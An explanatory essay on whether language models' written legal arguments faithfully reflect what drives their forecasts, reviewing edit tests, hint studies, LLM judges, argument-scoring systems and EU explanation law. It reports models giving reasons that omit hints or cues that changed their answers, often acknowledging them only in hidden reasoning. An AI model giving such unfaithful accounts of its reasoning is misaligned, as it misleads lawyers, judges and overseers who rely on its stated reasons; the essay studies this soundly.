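A language model produces text in order, and each new word can depend on everything before it. A researcher can therefore stop the model before it states its claim, change part of the argument, and let it continue. The case file stays the same. For the warehouse argument, the changes might look like this:

| Part | Altered text | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | The worker received one informal warning and no hearing. | The claim fails |
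| Warrant | A dismissal is fair only after three written warnings. | The claim fails |
| Backing | A section of the Act about holiday pay | The warrant loses its support |
| Qualifier | Possibly | The same claim, with less confidence |
| Rebuttal | The employer refused an internal appeal, and did so here. | The claim fails |

Suppose the researcher inserts the three-warnings rule and the model still concludes that the dismissal stands. The warrant may have had no influence on the claim, or the model may have recognised the new rule as false and applied the correct one, as a good lawyer would. If the model writes that the rule is wrong, the reader can see what happened. It is more worrying if the model repeats the original claim without comment, because the printed argument no longer supports that claim.

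A change in the claim is also ambiguous. It shows that the model can follow a warrant someone else inserted into its text, but in the original run the model may have reached the outcome before it generated the warrant.

The edit must not reveal the expected answer. An edit such as "A dismissal is fair only after three written warnings, so this one was unfair" would test only whether the model can copy a conclusion. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) rules out such edits. It also requires the new step to keep the same names and units, keep any quantifiers (words such as "all" or "some") that are not being tested, and introduce no contradictions beyond those the change directly implies.

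This type of test dates from 2023, when Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks, so evidence that written reasons drove a model's answers to maths problems is only weak evidence that they drive its predictions in employment law.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) argues that editing the written steps overstates how much they matter. In its stricter test, researchers run the model on a variant of the problem in which one step has a different result. They then copy the model's internal activations for that step into the original run, at the words where the model stated the step. They count a success only if the final answer changes to the one the new result implies. The more capable of two models did better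 on this test. The tasks were synthetic, and the method needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial systems.

In law, *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) comes closest to replacing the warrant or its backing, although it changed the question rather than the written reasons. The researchers gave open models the facts of a European human rights case and asked whether there was a breach of Article 8 (private and family life), then asked about Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment) with the same facts. They told each model to name the authority it relied on.

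Seven models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of outputs across four legal tasks. Changing the authority changed the verdict much less often. For the two articles above, six models changed their verdicts in 31% to 59% of cases. Rewording the question without changing its meaning changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in the five models tested, so part of the effect comes from wording.

A model that kept the same verdict was not necessarily wrong, because a state may have breached both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also used cases in which the two correct answers differ. On another task, they replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the models changed their choice of holding in at most 22% of cases. That seems reasonable, because the surrounding text still described the dispute. Each comparison used only about 30 cases per model, but the gap between naming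 an authority and depending on it is large enough to matter. A lawyer who confirms that the backing is correct learns little about why the model made its forecast.

### Adding a cue that should not matter

In a cue test, the researcher knows what changed the prediction because they added it. Suppose they add a line to the warehouse file saying that a law professor thinks the dismissal was unfair, and the prediction switches to a win for the worker. Faithful reasons would mention the professor. If the model instead writes that the hearing was too short, its argument may look sound but omits what changed the prediction.

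This test is the clearest way to catch unfaithful reasons, but passing it does not prove that a model's reasons are faithful. The reasons may state that the model followed the professor in this file, yet omit the influence of the company's name in the next.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues such as a suggested answer changed models' responses without appearing in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that reason at length before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

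Young repeated the experiment on 12 newer or comparable open models, using 498 general-knowledge and science questions and six types of hint. The share of hint-driven answers that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. It also varied with the type of hint, and was 53.9% for the opinion of a supposed expert and 35.5% for a hint to stay consistent with an earlier answer. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

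Much of the acknowledgement appears where an ordinary user would not see it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the hidden reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint. In 10,506 cases where the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

- 55.4% had such words only in the hidden reasoning.
- 32.4% had them in both.
- 0.5% had them only in the visible answer.
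- 11.8% had them in neither.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used none of these words in its 819 visible answers, although they appeared in 93% of its hidden reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B was much more transparent, with a gap between its hidden reasoning and visible answers in only 19.6% of cases.

The 55.4% may be too high. The keywords include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear for other reasons, especially in hidden reasoning, which is typically far longer than the answer. Some models may also have chosen the wrong answer independently of the hint. Even so, the results should concern a lawyer who receives only the finished argument. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same comparison for GPT-5.4, because the company does not release the model's hidden reasoning. Recent models also solve more problems without any visible reasoning, which leaves less text that could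 reveal an influence.

### LLM judges that fit their reasons to a label

The same problem affects the LLM judges that researchers use to grade legal arguments. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare pairs of summaries. Each summary had a label attributing it to a language model or an older program. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the labels should have made no difference.

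The LLM judges received swapped labels first and then the correct ones. With a plain prompt, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. When misleading labels left the verdict unchanged, Tapwal and colleagues report that the explanation still changed by 0.75 to 0.81, where 1 means as different as possible. That seems too high for two explanations of the same verdict, and the figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

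They also tried two ways of structuring the task. One asked for an assessment of accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The other made the LLM judge write notes with quoted evidence, fixed those notes, and allowed it to score the summaries only from them. To test both, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text:

| Prompt | Shift in verdicts towards the padded summary |
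|---|---|
| Plain | 4 to 11 percentage points |
| Four criteria | 9 to 14 percentage points |
| Evidence fixed first | 0 to 2 percentage points |

Adding criteria alone made the problem worse, possibly because the LLM judges could then score the padding as completeness. Toulmin templates could create a similar problem, since a model can fill their headings with reasons for a verdict it was already likely to give. Asking for the evidence first seems more promising and resembles the forward-written reasons that worked best for Kang and colleagues.

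Several limitations weaken the evidence-first results somewhat. The evidence-first prompt led the LLM judges to call 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs a tie, while the plain prompt produced almost no ties, so fewer preferences could shift. Tapwal and colleagues also tested only summaries and gave no confidence intervals. A model can also select quotations to suit a verdict it has not yet written down.

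### Using the reasons to predict the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that cue tests become less useful as models improve, because the cues influence stronger models less often. They propose testing whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on other cases. For example, the warehouse argument implies that the model would predict a loss for the employer if the warnings were removed, but that changing the worker's age would make no difference. If the model behaves that way on the changed cases, the reader has learned something true about the model from the argument.

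In their experiment, another model sees a question, the first model's answer, and a similar question. It predicts the first model's answer to the similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%.

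Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions asked the model to classify a short profile, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and the paired profiles differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. This may be right, but another model's explanation gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. The explanations apparently conveyed mostly a sensible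 reason for the answer, which any competent model could have supplied.

Some explanations misled readers. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, a driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and gave the principle that one should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. In Toulmin's terms, it stated a general warrant but did not apply it to the swapped case.

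Explanations of moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain, at 6%, compared with 43% for a diabetes dataset. Legal cases could fall anywhere in this range, since none of the seven datasets came from law and a profile with a few features is much simpler than a case file. But a Toulmin argument should suit this test well, because its warrant and rebuttal show which changes would matter. A lawyer could run a small version by writing down what the argument implies for five variations of her client's case and asking the model about each.

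A successful prediction shows that the reasons are a useful guide to the model's behaviour near this case, but not that the model used them to reach its answer. Reasons written after the answer can still describe a pattern accurately.

### Computing the conclusion from the parts

A developer can avoid some of these doubts by not letting the language model decide the conclusion. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) have the model write arguments for and against a claim and score each from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then calculates the claim's strength.

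If the supporting arguments have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, their combined strength is s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and the combined strength a of the attacking arguments works the same way. The claim also has a starting score b. Then:

- If s is at least a, the strength is b + (1 − b)(s − a).
- If a is greater than s, the strength is b − b(a − s).

The system accepts a claim if its strength is above 0.5. Suppose the claim that the dismissal stands starts at 0.5, the argument from the warnings scores 0.8, and the argument that the worker had no appeal scores 0.6. The claim's strength is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6), or 0.60, so the system predicts a win for the employer. A lawyer who thinks the missing appeal is more serious can raise its score to 0.9. The strength then falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8), or 0.45, and the system predicts a loss for the employer.

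The last step is faithful by construction, because anyone can recalculate the result from the printed numbers. The lawyer can also dispute a particular score. Raising an attacking argument's score is guaranteed never to strengthen the claim, whereas there is no such guarantee with continuous prose.

The language model produced both the arguments and the scores, and neither is guaranteed to be faithful. If the company's name had already biased the model toward the employer, that bias could have led it to score the warnings 0.8 and the missing appeal 0.6. The formula would then accurately carry the bias into the forecast.

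The results also suggest that the arguments contribute less to the forecast than they appear to. On medical claims, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time when it supplied its own starting score for the claim and the system adjusted that score once for the arguments. With the starting score fixed at 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, it was right 74% of the time. Asking GPT-4o only for its confidence in the claim gave 82% accuracy. Much of the forecast in the more accurate version therefore comes from a starting score given without reasons.

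For legal rules, testing whether the conditions are met may be more suitable than computing a score. Dung's acceptability rule could do this for a set of Toulmin arguments. LexGuard, Chen and colleagues' system for criminal cases, uses a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Language models help translate the statutes, including their exceptions, into conditions, and Chen and colleagues test the translations on known cases. Two models, one acting as prosecutor and the other as defence lawyer, then extract facts from the case file and link each fact to the passage that supports it. The solver works out which statutes those facts satisfy.

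Chen and colleagues report that LexGuard is more accurate than the models they compared it with and less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Its rules come from statutes rather than from a model's confidence, so a lawyer can check them against the law. But GPT-5.2 still produces the final judgment, and someone should check that it matches the solver's result. The solver uses only the facts that the two models extract. If both models omit a sentence about the victim's knife, the solver will rule out self-defence, which is correct given the remaining facts. A developer can use the fact-editing test to check for this by adding such a sentence to the file and seeing whether the knife reaches the solver as a fact.

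## What judges and lawyers need from an explanation and what they get

A lawyer advising the warehouse on whether to settle wants to know what the forecast is based on. If it depends on the two written warnings, she can ask whether the company still has the letters and whether anyone will dispute them. She should ignore a forecast that depends on the company's name.

A judge who uses a model's output as a draft has less reason to care where it came from, because she will decide the case herself. She needs reasons that will survive an appeal, so the draft has to get the record and the law right and address the losing side's best point. Engel and colleagues report that courts in Shenzhen already use language models as decision aids and that Israel is rolling out a tool for its judiciary.

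The worker who loses his case wants to challenge the result, and he can attack the judge's published reasons on appeal. But if the judge followed the model without much thought, he would also want to know what the model relied on.

### Which court tools the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its intended use. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include helping judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular set of facts (point 8(a)). The same point covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Under Recital 61, as reproduced by DATUREX, AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

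A forecast for a judge therefore falls into this class once it suggests how the law applies to her case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples on both sides of the line:

| What the tool does | Status |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Suggests a decision based on the outcomes of similar cases | High-risk |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
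| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt, unless it also recommends whether to admit the claim |
| Lists facts in the file that a judge's finished draft doesn't address | Exempt, if it doesn't suggest the answers |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside the category |
| Assigns cases by workload and specialisation | Outside the category |

A high-risk tool remains high-risk even if a human makes the decision, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

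A tool that uses Toulmin's parts could fit the exemption for checking a finished draft. In the pedestrian case, it could flag that the judge's draft doesn't mention the reading of 62 km/h, but it would lose the exemption if it also stated what the reading proves. A tool that listed legal exceptions the judge had overlooked would be harder to classify, because the Commission's example covers only factual questions.

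Point 8(a) concerns tools for courts and dispute resolution bodies. A law firm forecasting a client's chances or an insurer deciding whether to settle therefore seems to fall outside it, even if they use the same model as the court. This position isn't final, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can give an authoritative interpretation.

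### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. They can ask for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, agentliability-eu's guide for organisations that use AI, notes that the duty falls on the organisation using the system rather than its developer, and that it applies even when a human made the decision. If the warehouse worker's judge relied on a model's draft, the worker would therefore ask the court rather than the software company for the explanation.

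On its face, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Prajescu and Confalonieri give August 2027, but the Act doesn't support that date. According to the current text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment whose official text is on EUR-Lex, postponed the main high-risk duties in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so that postponement doesn't appear to cover it.

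Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A court would have to decide whether a system can count as high-risk under Article 86 before Article 6 applies.

Some court tools may have even longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

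### A €10 phone contract and the procedure actually applied

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people an older right to demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU settled what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed showed very good credit. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information did not match the profiling behind the refusal.

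The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Dun & Bradstreet could not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it. If the actual profiling differed from what the company had told her, the company had to explain the difference.

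This comes close to a legal duty of faithfulness. The warehouse argument about warnings and a hearing is concise and intelligible, but if the forecast depended on the company's name, the argument does not describe the procedure actually applied.

The CJEU also suggested that, to explain profiling, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is the fact-editing test put to a different use. "With one written warning instead of two, the system would have predicted a loss for the employer" needs none of Toulmin's parts, and anyone able to run the system can check it. But an appeal court still wouldn't learn from it why the second warning matters in law.

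Checking such an explanation is harder for the person who receives it. An expert in the Austrian case thought CK should get the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that she could verify her own. The CJEU did not go that far. When an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A vendor of legal forecasts that owed such an explanation therefore could not refuse to give it simply by calling its model a trade secret.

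The ruling does not cover a judge who considers a draft and then makes up her own mind, because her decision is not solely automated. Nor does it cover a lawyer's private forecast, which is not a decision about anyone. It is less clear whether the ruling would cover a judge who accepted every draft unread.

Prajescu and Confalonieri argue that explanations built from arguments are the best way to satisfy both laws. Their case is convincing for the right to contest a decision, since a person can reply to a stated rule or exception more easily than to a list of important words. It is less convincing for explaining the procedure actually applied, because an argument describes that procedure only if the system computes its result from the argument. The scoring formula that Freedman and colleagues used meets this condition, but the language model still supplied the scores.

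### The realist objection

The law may require more of models than of judges, who, according to legal realists, often decide first and add the doctrine afterward. In one version of realism, the attitudinal model, judges decide according to their political preferences. According to Engel and colleagues, many realists regard a judicial opinion as mostly camouflage for the real reasons.

If that is right, most published opinions would fail a test of faithfulness, yet legal systems have worked with them for centuries. Appeal courts ask whether the stated reasons justify the result, not what the judge was thinking. A court could treat a model's draft the same way. Raina and colleagues used roughly this argument to defend grading GPT-5.4's visible assessment but not its hidden reasoning.

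This is a good argument about a single draft that a judge reviews. If she checks the facts and the law and agrees with the reasoning, the reasons become hers, and it matters little what produced the draft.

A doctrinal explanation doesn't help a lawyer who wants a forecast, and it arguably serves her even worse if legal realists are right that outcomes depend partly on who the judge is. An accurate model should then pick up the judge's tendencies, and the most useful explanation for her would be "this judge usually sides with employees." An explanation based on doctrine about warnings and hearings would hide that.

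The realists' premise is also in dispute. Formalists hold that the facts and the law determine the outcome. Engel and colleagues describe the debate as unresolved but moving towards a middle position, in which judges pursue their preferences within limits, including the duty to justify a decision in legal terms. Doctrine may work by directing a judge's attention to some aspects of a dispute and away from others. The studies they cite suggest that precise rules discipline judges more than loose standards do. They also suggest that district courts that disagree with the Supreme Court write more complex reasons to conceal the disagreement, which they would not need to do if their reasons didn't constrain them.

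Engel and colleagues applied the same debate to models, treating a forecast made without doctrine as the counterpart of the attitudinal model. Supplying the law improved the forecasts, so legal material can influence a model's predictions, but this doesn't establish that any particular written argument did.

### What binds a judge but not a model

A judge's written reason can open her ruling to review and constrain her later decisions, even if the reason is insincere. Suppose a judge who dislikes an employer rules for the worker and writes that a dismissal after purely oral warnings is unfair. A higher court can reverse her if that rule is wrong. If an employer she likes comes before her next month, having given only oral warnings, she has to apply the rule or explain why that case is different.

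A model's stated rule does not bind its next forecast in this way. When Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the driving dilemma, it stated a principle against active measures, then broke it when they swapped the men and women. The contrast is weaker if a judge adopts the model's draft, because the reasons in a signed judgment have the same legal effect whoever wrote the first version.

Judges also answer for their reasons personally. Engel and colleagues point out that models don't hope for promotion, have no reputation to protect among colleagues, and have little reason to fear losing their powers. A judge who signs a draft takes on that responsibility, but this protects the parties only if she has time to check the draft. Engel and colleagues doubt that a human judge in the loop can do much. Her time is under pressure because courts often want these tools to work faster. India had more than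 51 million pending cases in March 2025.

The strongest reason to care about faithfulness is probably scale. A biased judge affects her own cases, and her colleagues and the appeal court may not share her bias. If every court in a country uses the same model, the same hidden influence affects them all, possibly including the court that hears the appeal.

Suppose an irrelevant detail, such as a company's name, changes the result in one of every 200 judgments a model drafts. A judge with 400 cases a year would sign two affected judgments and have almost no chance of noticing. In a system with 200,000 cases a year, 1,000 results would change. Each judgment might still read well, because a close case usually has a respectable argument for either side. Someone would have to test the model across many files to find the pattern.

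Prajescu and Confalonieri describe how the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The algorithm was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authority told families it suspected to repay their benefits. The system wrote no legal arguments, but if it had added a fluent paragraph about missing receipts to each file, the pattern would probably have been even harder to see.

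Lawyers could also exploit a hidden influence. Engel and colleagues expect them to draft submissions to trigger a favourable assessment. A lawyer gets only one attempt per case with a human judge, but if anyone can use the model, she could test hundreds of versions on it and file the one that wins most often.

So the realist objection affects who should test for faithfulness more than whether anyone should. A judge can reasonably focus on whether the draft is sound. The court administration that buys the model should run the edits and cue tests, since only it can see thousands of cases.

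### Vichara's explanations and three advocates

Studies of legal users have mostly measured whether they like an explanation. One example is *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026), which presents a system for Indian appeals. The system labels each sentence by its function, extracts the individual decisions made during the case, summarises what the present court ruled, and then predicts whether the court granted the appeal. Because it searches for the court's own rulings and reasoning, its task is closer to reading a judgment than forecasting one.

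Vichara divides each explanation into sections on the facts, the legal issues, the applicable law and precedents, the reasoning, and the predicted conclusion. These sections only partly match Toulmin's layout, because the law section can mix warrant and backing, and the format has no place for a qualifier or rebuttal.

Three practising advocates with seven or eight years' experience rated 25 explanations from each of four models. They had the case document and the predicted outcome, and scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for clarity, linking (how well it connects the facts to the predicted outcome) and usefulness to a legal professional. The accuracy figures below come from a larger test on 3,044 appeals.

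| Model | Correct predictions | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 |

The advocates gave GPT-4o mini good ratings and agreed with one another fairly well (κ between 0.63 and 0.70). Automatic scoring could not have replaced them, because measures of word overlap with expert-written explanations mostly ranked Qwen first, while the advocates ranked it near the bottom.

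However, the ratings are a poor guide to which predictions to trust. Mistral was the least accurate of the four models but had the second-highest-rated explanations. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but GPT-4o mini's results also suggest the problem. It averaged 4.96 for linking, so the three advocates together deducted only three of 375 possible points. The model gets nearly one prediction in five wrong, so a random sample of 25 would include four or five wrong ones. Even if all three points were deducted from the explanations for those predictions, these explanations would have averaged at least 4.75.

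The advocates may not have made a mistake, because a 5 on the scale means that the explanation "clearly supports the predicted decision", and a good argument can support a wrong prediction. Nobody asked them whether the prediction was right or whether each authority stood for what the explanation claimed.

Nair and Anish write that the structured format lets legal professionals "quickly assess the legal soundness of predictions", but they didn't time anyone or compare the format with ordinary prose. They removed four stages of the system one at a time, and ratings fell each time, but every version kept the stage that writes the five sections. The ratings for the full system and the reduced versions also probably cover different samples, because the full system's ratings are identical to those from the earlier set of 25 explanations, although Nair and Anish say that the advocates rated 15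 for this test.

The earlier study by Nigam and colleagues, from which Nair and Anish took their definitions of clarity and linking, is the closest thing to a comparison with prose because its explanations were free-form. But it used a different model and different input, so comparing its ratings with Vichara's wouldn't show the effect of the format.

### GroundWork and an attorney's view of the parts

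In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an interface around all six parts of Toulmin's argument model. A language model extracts the parts from a set of documents and links each one to its source passage. The user then assembles them into an argument on a workbench. She can add her own parts, mark a part as confirmed or questioned, or set a piece of evidence aside to see what still supports the claim.

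The model can propose changes to the argument, but they take effect only once the user accepts them. GroundWork marks any warrant missing from the sources as inferred. This helps a lawyer, who would otherwise have to find out for herself that no authority states the rule. A rebuttal can challenge a ground or a warrant as well as a claim, so the interface can represent the disputes about facts that Bex and Prakken's logic leaves out.

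Vink and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional US Air Force lawyer working on a real event, the Sutherland Springs shooting. The Air Force had failed to report the gunman's criminal record to the FBI, and the lawyer wants to test the claim that this failure caused the deaths. She loads six documents, including the trial court's findings and the government's appeal brief, and most of the evidence supports the claim. When she excludes the evidence from one inspector general's report, half the support disappears. A prose summary probably wouldn't show her how much of the support depended on that document. The developers created this demonstration themselves, and no practising lawyer carried it out.

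For the expert study, the researchers recruited four participants through their professional networks: a data analyst, a business executive, an immunology researcher and one practising attorney. In hour-long video sessions, each described how they usually worked and then discussed a guided demonstration. They highly valued keeping the links between claims and sources. The executive liked being able to agree with one part and reject another.

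The attorney's comments suggest that Toulmin's parts fall short for legal work because they don't show how much weight a precedent carries. Two precedents can play the same role in an argument but carry very different weight because one comes from a supreme court and the other from a trial court, or because one is much older. She called asking where a source comes from and how credible it is "the biggest thing that we do in the background". If the backing field contains only a case name, she has to look this up herself. Adding the court and the date would be easy and would help with the authority-status check that Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend.

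She also said that attorneys work in different ways and value the freedom to play around with material. The data analyst expressed a related worry more strongly, describing their existing process as a way of learning to understand the documents. A ready-made argument may remove some of that learning. A judge could lose some of it too, since she may discover while writing her reasons that she cannot justify her first view.

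The study involved four people and one lawyer, so it is useful for design but provides little evidence about performance. Vink and colleagues state that they did not compare GroundWork with other interfaces. They also warn that a coherent structure gives users something to examine but isn't evidence that the reasoning is sound.

### Testing whether lawyers catch planted errors

Vichara and GroundWork provide no direct evidence that dividing an argument into Toulmin's parts helps lawyers find mistakes, although participants in both studies liked what they saw. Neither study planted errors for participants to find, and neither compared Toulmin's parts with the same argument in prose. In 2025, Prajescu and Confalonieri listed validation in judicial settings among the field's open challenges.

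Neither study measured over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong output that the reader would have rejected without the model's help. Lawyers have done this in real cases, filing invented or misapplied authorities. But court records contain only the errors that reached the court, so we can't use them to learn how often lawyers catch one in time or whether a different layout would have helped.

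Researchers could run a fairly simple controlled experiment by giving lawyers case files with forecasts, some sound and some containing one planted error. Half the lawyers would read the arguments divided into Toulmin's parts, and half would read them in prose. Both versions would need the same content, because if only the Toulmin version mentioned that the driver might have been speeding, the experiment would measure the value of an extra warning rather than the layout.

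The researchers would have to count the sound arguments that readers wrongly reject as well as the errors they find. Suppose that readers of prose find six of ten planted errors and wrongly reject one of ten sound arguments, while readers of the separate parts find eight and wrongly reject five. The second group found more errors, but it may just have been more suspicious of everything. Time matters too, because a layout that helps readers catch one more error but takes them an extra hour per case may not be worth using.

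A study could measure over-reliance by asking each lawyer to estimate the outcome before and after seeing the forecast. The important cases are those where her first estimate was right and the forecast was wrong. If the version in parts made her switch to the wrong answer more often, it would be persuading her rather than helping her check the forecast. That could happen even if she found more planted errors in the other cases, because a full set of headings can make an argument look more thorough than it is.

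The errors should cover different parts of the argument, since the layout may help with some more than others. A wrong citation or an overbroad rule should be easier to find when it has its own line. A missing exception might be no easier to find unless the rebuttal field prompts the lawyer to look for one. The researchers could also include a few forecasts that an irrelevant cue had changed, each paired with an accurate and legally sound argument. Neither group could identify these forecasts from the argument alone, so lawyers' trust in them would show how much a good argument can lead people to accept a bad forecast.
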